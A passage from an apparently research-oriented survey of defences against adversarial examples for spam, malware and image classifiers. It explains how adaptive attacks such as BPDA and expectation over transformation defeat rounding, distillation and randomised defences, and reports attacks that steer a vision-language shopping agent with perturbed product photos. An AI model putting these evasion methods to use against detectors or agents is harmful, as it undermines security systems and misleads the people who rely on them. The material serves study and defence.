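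The PDF malware results were less clear. The classifier was a nonlinear SVM that counted 114 keywords, the feature search ran backward, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. The new method usually did better on average, but against an attacker with full knowledge, few of the differences were statistically significant because results varied so much between runs. Against the attacker with a surrogate, the advantage was significant for the three smaller feature sets once the attacker could add more than a few keywords. The search had mostly chosen keywords that are more common in malicious files, and an attacker who can only add keywords cannot lower those counts.

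Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, dispute the idea that small feature sets weaken a classifier. They argue that comparisons between models of different sizes should use the proportion of features changed rather than the raw number. By that standard the two-word spam filter is stronger, since the attacker has to change half its features but only two fifths of the larger filter's. They found that linear models with fewer features required larger relative changes and that the adversarial examples differed more from genuine data, though using fewer features could reduce accuracy.

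The right measure depends on what limits the attacker. Each word a spammer has to alter takes effort, whatever fraction of the dictionary it represents, so the raw count better reflects how hard evasion is. The relative measure becomes useful if the defender also runs a detector for unusual inputs.

### When one feature can stand in for another

Counting changed words assumes that each change costs the attacker something. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, point out that many changes cost nothing. A spammer can write "cash" for "money" or "pr1ze" for "prize" and keep the whole sales pitch. Earlier models measured the attacker's cost as

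c(x′, x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

where aᵢ is the importance of feature i to the attacker. Replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, one deletion and one addition. Li and Vorobeychik give each feature a set Fᵢ of features that can stand in for it, and charge the attacker only for what no substitute makes up:

c(x′, x) = Σᵢ min aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢ|, over the changed features j in Fᵢ

The swap from "money" to "cash" now costs zero.

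This makes feature selection riskier, because a word that the designer discarded as redundant may be the synonym an attacker needs. Li and Vorobeychik trained four types of classifier on the Enron email collection, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features, then simulated attackers who could alter up to two letters in a word. The classifiers generally needed more words to reach their lowest error when there were attackers. A designer who selects features using clean data is therefore likely to choose too few.

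Their simpler remedy is to merge each set of substitutes into one feature, which is present if any of its members is. Swapping "prize" for "pr1ze" then leaves the feature unchanged, provided that the designer included "pr1ze" in the set. Their second remedy is a game in which the learner commits to a linear classifier and each spammer responds with the easiest evasion it can find. The program solves the game for a first set of attacks, computes the spammers' best replies to the resulting classifier, adds these to the set, and repeats until no new attacks appear. It groups the spammers into about 100 clusters to keep the computation manageable.

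Merging substitute features often beat earlier game-based methods on the Enron emails but did relatively poorly on a second spam collection. The game did better than the alternatives on all three datasets, and it used more features when the attackers were stronger. However, the simulated attackers in the main comparison could make only five or ten queries each and did not know the weights, so the results do not show how well either remedy works against a white-box attacker.

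### Capping the weights of an Android malware detector

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* applied even weighting to Drebin, a linear SVM that detects Android malware. The version in the study used 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. If an attacker changes K features, the average drop in the score f per change satisfies

( f(x) − f(x′) ) / K ≤ (1/K) Σₖ |w₍ₖ₎| ≤ maxⱼ |wⱼ|

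where the sum runs over the K largest weights. Limiting the largest weight therefore limits what any single change can achieve. The secure version, Sec-SVM, trains like an ordinary SVM except that every weight must stay between a lower and an upper bound.

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* measured detection rates at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps. An attacker with full knowledge could reduce the ordinary detector's rate to 60% by changing two features, but had to change fifteen to reduce Sec-SVM's rate to the same level. Sec-SVM's largest weight was about 0.5, compared with about 2.5 for the ordinary detector and about 1 for an average of 50 SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. Without an attack, the averaged SVMs detected over 96% of malware and Sec-SVM detected slightly less.

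The bounds also made the attack mostly remove features rather than add them. Tuning had set a tighter limit on the weights of harmless-looking features than on those of suspicious ones, so adding harmless-looking features gained the attacker little. Removing a system call from an app is much harder than adding one, and a mistake can stop the app from running.

Spreading weight evenly across features cannot help once the attacker changes enough of them. In a mimicry attack, malicious apps with many altered features ended up with nearly the same feature values as harmless ones, and no choice of weights can separate identical inputs.

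Weighting features evenly also suits only one kind of attack budget. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* reports that the best penalty on a linear classifier's weights depends on the type of attack. A cap on the largest weight suits an attacker who may change only a few features. An attacker on images can usually change every pixel by up to ε, and for a given ε the largest possible shift in a linear model's score depends only on the sum of the absolute weights. Spreading the same total weight more evenly doesn't change that sum, so it doesn't help against this attacker.

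### Features that an attack cannot do without

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, looked for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malware's malicious behaviour. An example in a PDF file is the entry that runs a script when the document opens. The team studied two detectors that look at the structure of a file, and found eight conserved features among the roughly 6,000 that SL2013 uses and seven among the 961 that its successor, Hidost, uses.

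Ordinary feature selection does not reliably select conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to choose the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved. Some features separate the classes well only because attackers have not bothered to change them. For instance, many malicious PDFs name no author, but an attacker can easily add one.

A classifier that used only the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML, an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF and runs each version in a sandbox to check that it is still malicious. But it was a poor detector, missing 11% of unaltered malware at a threshold that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and used the conserved ones to restrict adversarial training. For each malicious training file, they searched for feature values that looked as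 harmless as possible while staying close to the original, without changing the conserved features. They retrained the classifier on the results and repeated the process until they found no new evasions or reached a fixed number of rounds.

Without the restriction, the simulated attacker can remove the features that make a file dangerous, and the classifier then learns to flag harmless files. The table gives the share of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

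| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16% | 2% |
| Retrained, any feature may change | 62% | 70% |
| Retrained, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Retrained, only JavaScript features fixed | 100% | 53% |
| Retrained on EvadeML's own output | 96% | 98% |

Retraining on EvadeML's output appears to work as well against EvadeML as fixing the conserved features, but it gave the detectors little protection against other attacks. Against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose which features to add, most of the retrained detectors caught no files, while those trained with conserved features caught every file.

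Attackers can also hide conserved features from a detector. The PDF format lets a file spell names such as "JavaScript" in numeric character codes, which PDF readers decode but a copy of the PDFrate detector did not. Tong and colleagues rewrote seven names this way, and a classifier that relied only on conserved features then missed every malicious file. This is also cross-substitution, but it swaps spellings within the file rather than one feature for another. The version that kept all its features and was retrained with the conserved ones fixed still caught 98% of the malicious files.

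Both detectors lost little accuracy. The probability that SL2013 scored a random malicious file above a random harmless one stayed over 99.9%, and for Hidost it was about 99.8%. But the losses were concentrated at very low false positive rates, where a malware detector has to operate because most files are harmless. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that retraining on adversarial examples had drastically increased false positives in earlier work. It therefore trains for provable robustness only against small changes to the tree of objects in a PDF, and finds that this also makes evasion harder for attackers who make larger changes.

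### Classifiers that added content cannot fool

Adding content to a malicious program is usually easier than taking something out. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, build a classifier around this asymmetry. A classifier f is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where x ≤ x′ means that no feature is lower in x′ than in x. If an attacker can only raise feature values, no change will turn a "malicious" verdict into a "harmless" one, even if the attacker knows every parameter.

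For a linear model, this means that no weight may be negative. The toy spam filter would have to ignore "meeting" and "invoice". A spammer could then evade it only by removing words, and would have to remove both "prize" and "claim". The filter would also make new mistakes. A colleague's message containing "urgent", "claim", "meeting" and "invoice" would score 2.5 instead of 0.

Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories of features from an existing malware detector to determine in which direction an attacker could easily change each one, and kept all or part of eight. They kept records of the files a program opens, because removing a file access may break the malware, but dropped network addresses, because an attacker can move to another server. A program can load the same library function when it starts or while it runs, and an attacker can easily swap one for the other, so they merged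 the two into a single feature, as Li and Vorobeychik do with synonyms.

Incer and colleagues trained and tested the classifier, a set of decision trees with a monotonic constraint, on more than a million programs. It detected 62% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, about 13% less than an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features. They call this loss the "cost of security". It is much larger than the loss from capping weights or retraining with conserved features, but the guarantee is stronger because it holds for any number of additions. The guarantee does not cover malware that the classifier already misses, or an attacker who removes a suspicious feature.

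The same idea works for detectors that monitor programs as they run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes models in which each new line in a program's activity log can only raise the probability that the program is malicious, so harmless-looking activity cannot cancel an earlier alarm.

Microsoft has used monotonic models in its Defender antivirus service since late 2018. They detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, so the company combines the results of both. Microsoft says that on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one monotonic model blocked malware that nothing else blocked. Combining the models avoids most of the loss in detection, but the guarantee holds for the whole system only if harmless features cannot make it override a monotonic model's detection.

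Malware authors can sometimes get a program signed by a trusted authority, although Incer and colleagues kept digital signatures as a feature because they assumed this would be difficult. Microsoft describes attackers who impersonated registered businesses to obtain valid certificates, and LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial companies in 2019, had a trusted signature. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore certificates.

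## Coarsening and transforming features

A designer can record features less precisely instead of dropping or reweighting them. Rounding pixels to a few shades, blurring an image and replacing a list of app features with hashes all discard detail, which may also erase an attacker's small changes. Some of these transformations also leave an attacker without a useful gradient. None of the transformations needs a secret, so their value depends on how well they work against an attacker who knows about them.

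### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argue that images give attackers more room than classifiers need. A greyscale pixel usually has 256 possible values, yet people can read a handwritten digit in pure black and white. Their detector looks for inputs on which the classifier changes its mind when detail disappears:

1. It makes a copy of the image with fewer shades. To reduce a pixel value between 0 and 1 to b bits, it multiplies the value by 2ᵇ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ᵇ − 1 again. With one bit, every pixel becomes 0 or 1.
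2. It makes a smoothed copy by replacing each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated bright or dark pixels.
3. It runs the same classifier on the original and on each copy, and obtains a list of class probabilities g for each.
4. It adds up the differences between the two lists, ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁, and keeps the largest total from any copy.
5. It rejects the image if this score exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets so that at most 5% of a sample of legitimate images exceed it.

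Suppose a two-class model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for an image, and 0.2 and 0.8 for its squeezed copy. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, on a scale from 0 to 2. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so a score of 1.4 would lead to rejection.

Xu and colleagues tested the detector against eleven attacks by an adversary who had full access to the classifier but did not know about the squeezing. The detector caught 98% of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST (the standard collection of handwritten digits), 85% on CIFAR-10, and 86% on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). It wrongly rejected 4% to 8% of legitimate images and did not require retraining the classifier.

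The crudest attack, FGSM, evaded the detector most often. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught only 21% of FGSM examples, but at least 98% of those from the attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Such a small change leaves an example just across the decision boundary, where rounding can easily move it back. FGSM makes the largest change it is allowed, so its examples can land farther from the boundary.

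Rounding can also fail to weaken such a perturbation. Suppose the permitted shades are a distance Δ apart and the pixel values are spread evenly between them. If an attacker raises every pixel by ε, which is less than Δ, a share ε/Δ of the pixels cross into the next shade. Each of those moves by Δ, so the average pixel still moves by ε, and the average effect on a linear model is unchanged. Rounding works better on handwritten digits because most of their pixels are close to black or white. With one-bit rounding, a change of 0.3 has no effect on a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. One-bit rounding alone raised accuracy under FGSM from 54% to 92% on MNIST, while four-bit rounding on CIFAR-10 raised it only from 15% to 21%.

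### Why rounding hides the gradient

Take a classifier that looks at a single pixel, x, and calls it bright if the score 2x − 1 is at least 0. The defender adds one-bit rounding:

g(x) = 0 if x < 0.5, and 1 if x ≥ 0.5

score = 2g(x) − 1

A pixel at 0.46 now scores −1, so the classifier classifies it as dark. An attacker who may change the pixel by 0.05 computes the slope of the score, which by the chain rule is the slope of the classifier, 2, times the slope of g. Because g is flat everywhere except at the jump, the product is 2 × 0 = 0. FGSM multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is 0, so the pixel doesn't change. A PGD step from the same point doesn't change it either.

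But raising the pixel to 0.50 changes the score from −1 to +1, and the classifier without rounding switches its answer at the same point. In this example, rounding hides the direction in which to look for an adversarial example but doesn't remove any.

Xu and colleagues describe the same weakness in a full image. If every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51, a person sees plain grey, but one-bit rounding turns the image into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wants. They therefore advise against using a squeezer alone and instead compare the classifier's outputs with and without squeezing, which would expose this trick.

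### Three causes of obfuscated gradients, and BPDA

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) classifies obfuscated gradients by cause. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence is numerically unstable or includes a non-differentiable step such as rounding. Stochastic gradients vary between runs because the defence makes random choices, and attackers counter them with expectation over transformation (EOT). Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, often because the defence runs a long iterative computation before classifying the input.

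BPDA deals with shattered gradients. With h as the smooth stand-in for a problem step g, the attacker repeats the following:

1. **Forward pass.** Run the defended model exactly as it is, including g, and compute the loss.
2. **Backward pass.** Backpropagate from the loss to the output of g as usual. At g, use the slope of h instead, and continue back to the input.
3. **Update.** Move the input in the direction that raises the loss, and project it back into the budget, as in PGD.
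4. **Check.** Stop if the real model, with g in place, now gives the wrong answer.

Rounding, blurring and JPEG compression all return something close to their input. For such steps the attacker can simply use h(x) = x, whose slope is 1. If f is the rest of the model, the gradient becomes

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

In the one-pixel example, f(z) = 2z − 1. At x = 0.46, the forward pass gives g(x) = 0 and a score of −1. The backward pass gives a positive slope, 2 × 1 = 2, so the attacker brightens the pixel. With steps of 0.02, the pixel moves to 0.48, where the score and the estimated slope are unchanged, and then to 0.50, where the score becomes +1. The attack has used 0.04 of its 0.05 budget.

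BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is only approximate. The attack still has to use the real g in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested its attacks on nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. All nine had evidence of white-box robustness but no formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

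| Defence | Gradient problem | Images | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, including rounding and JPEG | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
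| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The perturbation budgets differ between tests, so the table does not rank the defences. Most tests allowed changes of about 8/255 per pixel, but the one for cascade adversarial training allowed half that. Where a paper combined its defence with adversarial training, the table gives the result for the defence alone.

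Coarsening can make a classifier less robust, as thermometer encoding shows. This method replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The original paper reported 50% accuracy under attack, and 80% with adversarial training added. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoded network had trained against a weak attack, which gave it little protection against a stronger one. The original results already suggested that the white-box attack was weak. It left accuracy at 80%, whereas adversarial examples made on a different model cut it to 67%, and a white-box attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack.

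### Feature squeezing against informed attackers

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked feature squeezing before BPDA existed. To get past rounding, they ran an ordinary optimisation attack from several random starting points and checked after every step whether the rounded image fooled the classifier. To get past smoothing, they built the median filter into the model they attacked. They succeeded on every image in the four settings below. The table gives the average change they needed, measured as a straight-line distance with pixel values between 0 and 1.

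| Squeezer | Change needed without it | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounding to 1 bit | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| MNIST, 3 × 3 median | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10, rounding to 3 bits | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 0.214 | 0.205 |

Smoothing gave no protection. Rounding made the attacker change the images about three to four times as much, though He and colleagues still considered the changes small. Their attack on rounding relied partly on luck, so a better attack might need smaller changes. They then attacked the combined detector by looking for examples on which the original and squeezed copies produced similar outputs. It was not much harder to fool than rounding alone.

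Xu and colleagues replied with a stricter MNIST detector, using a threshold about a hundredth of the one He and colleagues had attacked. The same attack then succeeded on 68% of images, but on only 1% when Xu and colleagues clipped its changes to 0.3 per pixel. The 1% figure is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack minimised the total distance, not the largest change to any pixel. An attacker with a limit of 0.3 per pixel would search within that limit from the start. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later evaded the joint detector by running existing attacks at higher strength, and found examples with little visible distortion.

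### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, left the input alone and changed how the network is trained. A classification network first computes a score for each class, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax can divide the scores by a number T, the temperature, before it converts them. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation uses this as follows:

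1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities as new labels. An image might be 80% a 7 and 20% a 1.
3. Train a second network on these labels at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

Training divides the second network's scores by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger than usual. The deployed network omits this division, so its scores stay large. If there are two classes and their scores differ by d, the probability of the leading class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and its slope with respect to d is p(1 − p). Increasing d from 5 to 500 reduces the slope from 0.0066 to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for an attacker to use. Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation shrank gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ and cut an attack's success on one network from 95% to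 below 0.5%.

The attack was JSMA, which changes a few selected pixels. As published, it uses the gradients of the scores themselves, so the vanishing slope doesn't explain its failure. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that JSMA failed because it treats all changes in the scores as equally important. A rise from −100 to −90 in a losing class counts as much as a fall from 10 to 0 in the leading one, although only the fall noticeably affects the output. Distillation magnifies the scores, which makes this flaw much worse.

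Carlini and Wagner's main correction was to divide the scores by T, apply softmax and take the gradient of the result. On MNIST, the attack's success rate against the distilled network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, and the attack changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, though they had tuned it for the distilled one. Their three later attacks succeeded every time against both kinds of network.

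Distillation did no better outside image recognition. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) found that it added no robustness to an Android malware classifier and lowered its accuracy from 93% to 91.6%.

### k-winners-take-all

Most defences with obfuscated gradients got them as a side effect. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) instead proposed a network that breaks its own gradients on purpose. It replaces the usual activation function, which acts on each neuron separately, with one that compares all the outputs y of a layer:

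φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest outputs, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a layer outputs (3.0, 2.9, 1.0) and k is 1. The next layer receives (3.0, 0, 0). If a small change to the input raises the second output by 0.2, the next layer receives (0, 3.1, 0) instead. Unlike with rounding, the slope is nonzero. It correctly describes how the current winner changes, but it doesn't capture the jump to a new winner. In a large network, small changes to the input keep changing the winners, so a gradient computed at one point soon stops being useful.

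According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the designers claimed almost no loss of clean accuracy and tested the network against several white-box attacks, including PGD. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) chose to study the defence because its success would have contradicted the common view that gradient masking is a basic flaw. But *Beware the Black-Box* reports that a 400-step PGD attack that averaged its gradient estimates showed that the network was vulnerable. Averaging helps because estimates taken over a neighbourhood can detect jumps that the gradient at a single point misses.

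### Hashing malware features

Many malware features are already either 0 or 1, so rounding cannot coarsen them. *HashTran-DNN* (Li, Baral and colleagues, 2018) instead coarsens groups of these features, using hash functions that tend to give similar inputs the same value. Unlike these functions, cryptographic hashes give very different values even to inputs that differ only slightly.

The simplest version picks K features at random and copies their values into a row. It repeats this L times, so that an app becomes a table of L rows, and a neural network classifies the table. If an attacker changes ε of the n features, the expected number of rows that stay exactly the same is

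L × (1 − ε/n)ᴷ

Li and colleagues used 13,596 features of Android apps. With K = 128, L = 256 and ten changed features, about 233 of the 256 rows should be unaffected. This average applies when the attacker chooses features independently of the random selection, but an attacker who can read the selection from the model may concentrate on features that appear in many rows.

Their stronger version replaces each copied value with a small decision tree. Each tree takes a random set of about 116 features and outputs only which of its eight leaves the app falls into, which means that many different apps produce the same output. They also train the network to reconstruct the hashed table from noisy copies, and reject any app it reconstructs badly. This catches apps with so many changes that they no longer resemble the training data.

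The test used 496 malicious apps, altered to evade an ordinary neural network that the attacker had trained with the same data and features. The table shows how many each classifier still recognised as malicious. The first three attacks could add at most ten features to an app.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | Hashing with trees and rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 58% | 99% | 97% |
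| Gradient descent towards harmless apps | 51% | 99% | 95% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 57% | 99% | 97% |
| Mimicry, no limit on additions | 13% | 85% | 93% |

Accuracy on unaltered apps was 91.7%, compared with 92.5% for the ordinary network. The rejection step mattered most against mimicry, where the trees alone recognised 74% of the altered apps.

All these attackers worked on a network without the hashing, so the results cover only attacks that don't go through it. Li and colleagues left white-box attacks to future work. Like rounding, decision trees have flat steps, so this defence has shattered gradients. An informed attacker could try BPDA with a smooth approximation of the trees, or train a surrogate that includes its own hashing layer. Until someone tests such an attack, the high figures in the last column are weak evidence of white-box robustness.

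### Newer defences and AI agents

Coarsening still appeals to designers because it takes little computation. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) applies it to a Windows malware detector, coarsening features more when the detector is less confident. The detector runs its classifier ten times with random neurons switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. If they vary little, the features keep eight bits. As the variation grows, the detector rounds them to six bits (multiples of 4) and then to four bits (multiples of 16). For uncertain files, it also gives weight to a second classifier that uses rawer features, such as counts of each byte value.

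The detector's clean accuracy was 91.0%, down 0.4 points, and attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time. With adversarial training, attacks succeeded 28.6% of the time, but it took about ten times the computation of an undefended classifier, against 1.76 times for the new method. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi assume a white-box attacker and pass gradients through the rounding as if its slope were 1, which is the simplest form of BPDA. The confidence measure is random, so a thorough attack should also average over its random choices with EOT.

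When the classifier is confident about a file, the file keeps all eight bits and depends less on the second classifier, so an attacker has good reason to make the model confidently wrong. A stronger test should try this attack. High-confidence examples had already defeated one of the detectors that Athalye and colleagues studied, even when the attacker did not know that the detector existed.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests coarsening on an AI agent that shops online. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at a rendered web page and picks one of five products. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel, a visible change that leaves the product recognisable. A non-adaptive attacker knows the model but not the defence, while an adaptive attacker also knows the defence and optimises through it, using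 BPDA for JPEG compression and averaging over random draws for added noise.

| Defence | Accuracy, attacker unaware of it | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, stronger setting | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Each figure comes from only 60 pages, but the drops for JPEG and noise are far larger than the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues conclude that these transformations protected the agent mostly because the attacker didn't know about them. Even before the attacker adapted, the protection was small. With no defence, one group of the altered photos made the agent choose the attacker's product on 37 of the 60 pages, which leaves at most 38% correct. JPEG at quality 60 hardly improved on that, because the attacker had prepared these photos to survive the compression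 and resizing that websites commonly apply. Some of the drop after the attacker adapted may also come from the extra optimisation steps used on each page.

In PRAC, an earlier study that Lin and colleagues cite, JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the attack's success against the agent's model from 93.3% to 21.6% when the attacker had not prepared for it. Optimising the attack through the compression raised its success to 53.3%.

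An attacker can also gain from a rough guess about the defence. In a separate test, the agent answered questions about text in photographs, and the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255. With JPEG compression at quality 20, the agent kept 66.9% accuracy against adversarial examples prepared for qualities between 60 and 95. When Lin and colleagues added examples prepared for qualities between 10 and 95, accuracy fell to 57.1%, although the attacker still did not know which quality the agent used.

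The diffusion purifiers in the table add noise to the page, then use an image-generating model to remove it and, ideally, the attacker's changes too. They were much more robust than JPEG, and at the standard setting they reduced accuracy on unaltered pages by a similar amount. But they are hard to attack well because their gradients have to pass through both the random noise and the image model. Lin and colleagues therefore treat 57.5% and 80.8% as upper limits on the purifiers' robust accuracy.

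## Randomising features at prediction time

An attacker who has all the parameters of a deterministic classifier can run a private copy, adjust an input until the copy misclassifies it, and know that the real system will make the same mistake. A defender can make this test unreliable by randomising part of the computation, with a fresh draw for each input.

### Random feature nullification

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, hide a random set of features from a neural network. For an input x with M features, the method works as follows:

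1. Draw a rate p from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and a small standard deviation, 0.05 in their tests.
2. Make a mask I, a row of M ones, and turn ⌈M·p⌉ of them into zeros, choosing the positions uniformly at random.
3. Multiply x by the mask entry by entry, which sets the chosen features to 0, and feed the result to the network.
4. During training, keep the mask while the network computes its output and updates its weights, then draw a new rate and a new mask for the next example.
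5. At prediction time, fix the rate at μ but still draw a new mask for every input.

Dropout, a common training technique, also switches off random parts of a network, but normally only during training.

Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot compute the gradient, because it depends on a mask that does not exist yet. The attacker can only guess a mask I\* and compute a perturbation δ for it. The network then receives

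(x + δ ⊙ I\*) ⊙ I = x ⊙ I + δ ⊙ I\* ⊙ I

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Only changes that survive both masks have any effect. At a rate of 80%, an attacker who adds ten features can expect the real mask to keep two of them.

They tested the method on activity logs from Windows programs, using 10,000 yes-or-no features that each recorded whether an event or a short sequence of events occurred. The attacker knew the model and could add up to ten features to a malicious program but could not remove any.

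| Training | Accuracy on unaltered programs | Altered malware still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| Dropout | 93.2% | 14.0% |
| Adversarial training | 92.7% | 26.1% |
| Nullification at 80% | 93.1% | 62.3% |
| Nullification and adversarial training | 94.8% | 68.8% |

Raising the masking rate from 10% to 90% increased detection of altered malware from 36.5% to 64.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 90.9%. Wang and colleagues concluded that an attacker could not craft an example tailored to the model. But their analysis assumes the attacker guesses a single mask, and when the mask removes eight of the ten additions the attacker is allowed, much of the protection comes from that limit.

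### Averaging over the defender's draws

An attacker does not need to guess the mask if the altered input works for most masks. Suppose an evasion succeeds when at least three altered features survive, and the mask hides each feature independently with probability 0.3. If the attacker alters exactly three, all of them survive with probability 0.7³, or 34%. If the attacker alters six, the chance that at least three survive is

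1 − (0.3⁶ + 6 × 0.7 × 0.3⁵ + 15 × 0.7² × 0.3⁴) = 93%

An attacker who can't make more edits can try again. The probability that at least one of three tries succeeds, with three edits each, is 1 − (1 − 0.343)³, or 72%. The example ignores the masking of the malicious features themselves, which would make evasion even easier.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) finds such inputs systematically. Let t be the defender's random transformation, drawn from a known distribution T. Instead of maximising the loss for one draw, the attacker maximises the expected loss within the budget:

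max over x′ of E[ J(w, t(x′), y) ], with t drawn from T

The expectation is a weighted sum over the possible draws, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient of the expected loss by averaging:

∇ E[ J(w, t(x′), y) ] = E[ ∇ J(w, t(x′), y) ] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ J(w, tᵢ(x′), y)

At each step of PGD, the attacker draws k new transformations, backpropagates through each, and moves the input by the sign of the average gradient. If a transformation contains a non-differentiable step, the attacker also uses BPDA.

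An evaluation that averages the gradient over too few draws makes a randomised defence look stronger than it is. Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages +0.2, and individual draws are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign only 58% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the right sign 98% of the time.

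### Stochastic activation pruning and random resizing

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, randomise the features in a network's hidden layers. If a layer outputs h₁, h₂ and so on, the method gives each output a probability in proportion to its size:

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

It then draws r outputs with replacement, using these probabilities, and sets any output it never draws to 0. It divides each remaining output by its probability of being drawn at least once, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, which keeps the average output unchanged.

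If a layer outputs (3, 1) and r = 2, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so the outputs survive with probability 0.94 and 0.44. Those that survive are scaled up to 3.2 and 2.29 respectively. The larger output nearly always survives with little change, so a designer can add pruning to a trained network without retraining it.

Dhillon and colleagues described the averaging attack but relied mainly on FGSM, which takes one step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaging ten draws at each. They also had to fix a numerical fault, because the method can divide by numbers close to zero, which makes the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% with a budget of 0.015 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) and to 0% with 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs, accuracy at the larger budget was below 10%, so the attack had found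 inputs that fooled the network under almost any draw.

Random resizing and padding failed in a similar way. This defence enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size below 331 × 331 and places it at random in a 331 × 331 frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its designers attacked it by optimising over a small fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack over many more computationally impossible. But an attacker only needs a good estimate of the average over all combinations, and Athalye and colleagues got one by drawing new combinations at every step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, again counting as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

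### Randomised discretisation

Rounding leaves an attacker a fixed jump to aim for. In *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, Zhang and Liang (2019) make the jump random:

1. Pick 100 pixels of the image at random, add noise to their colours, and choose a few of the results as centres, favouring colours far apart. The ImageNet tests used five centres.
2. Add Gaussian noise to every pixel.
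3. Replace each noisy pixel with the nearest centre, and classify the result.

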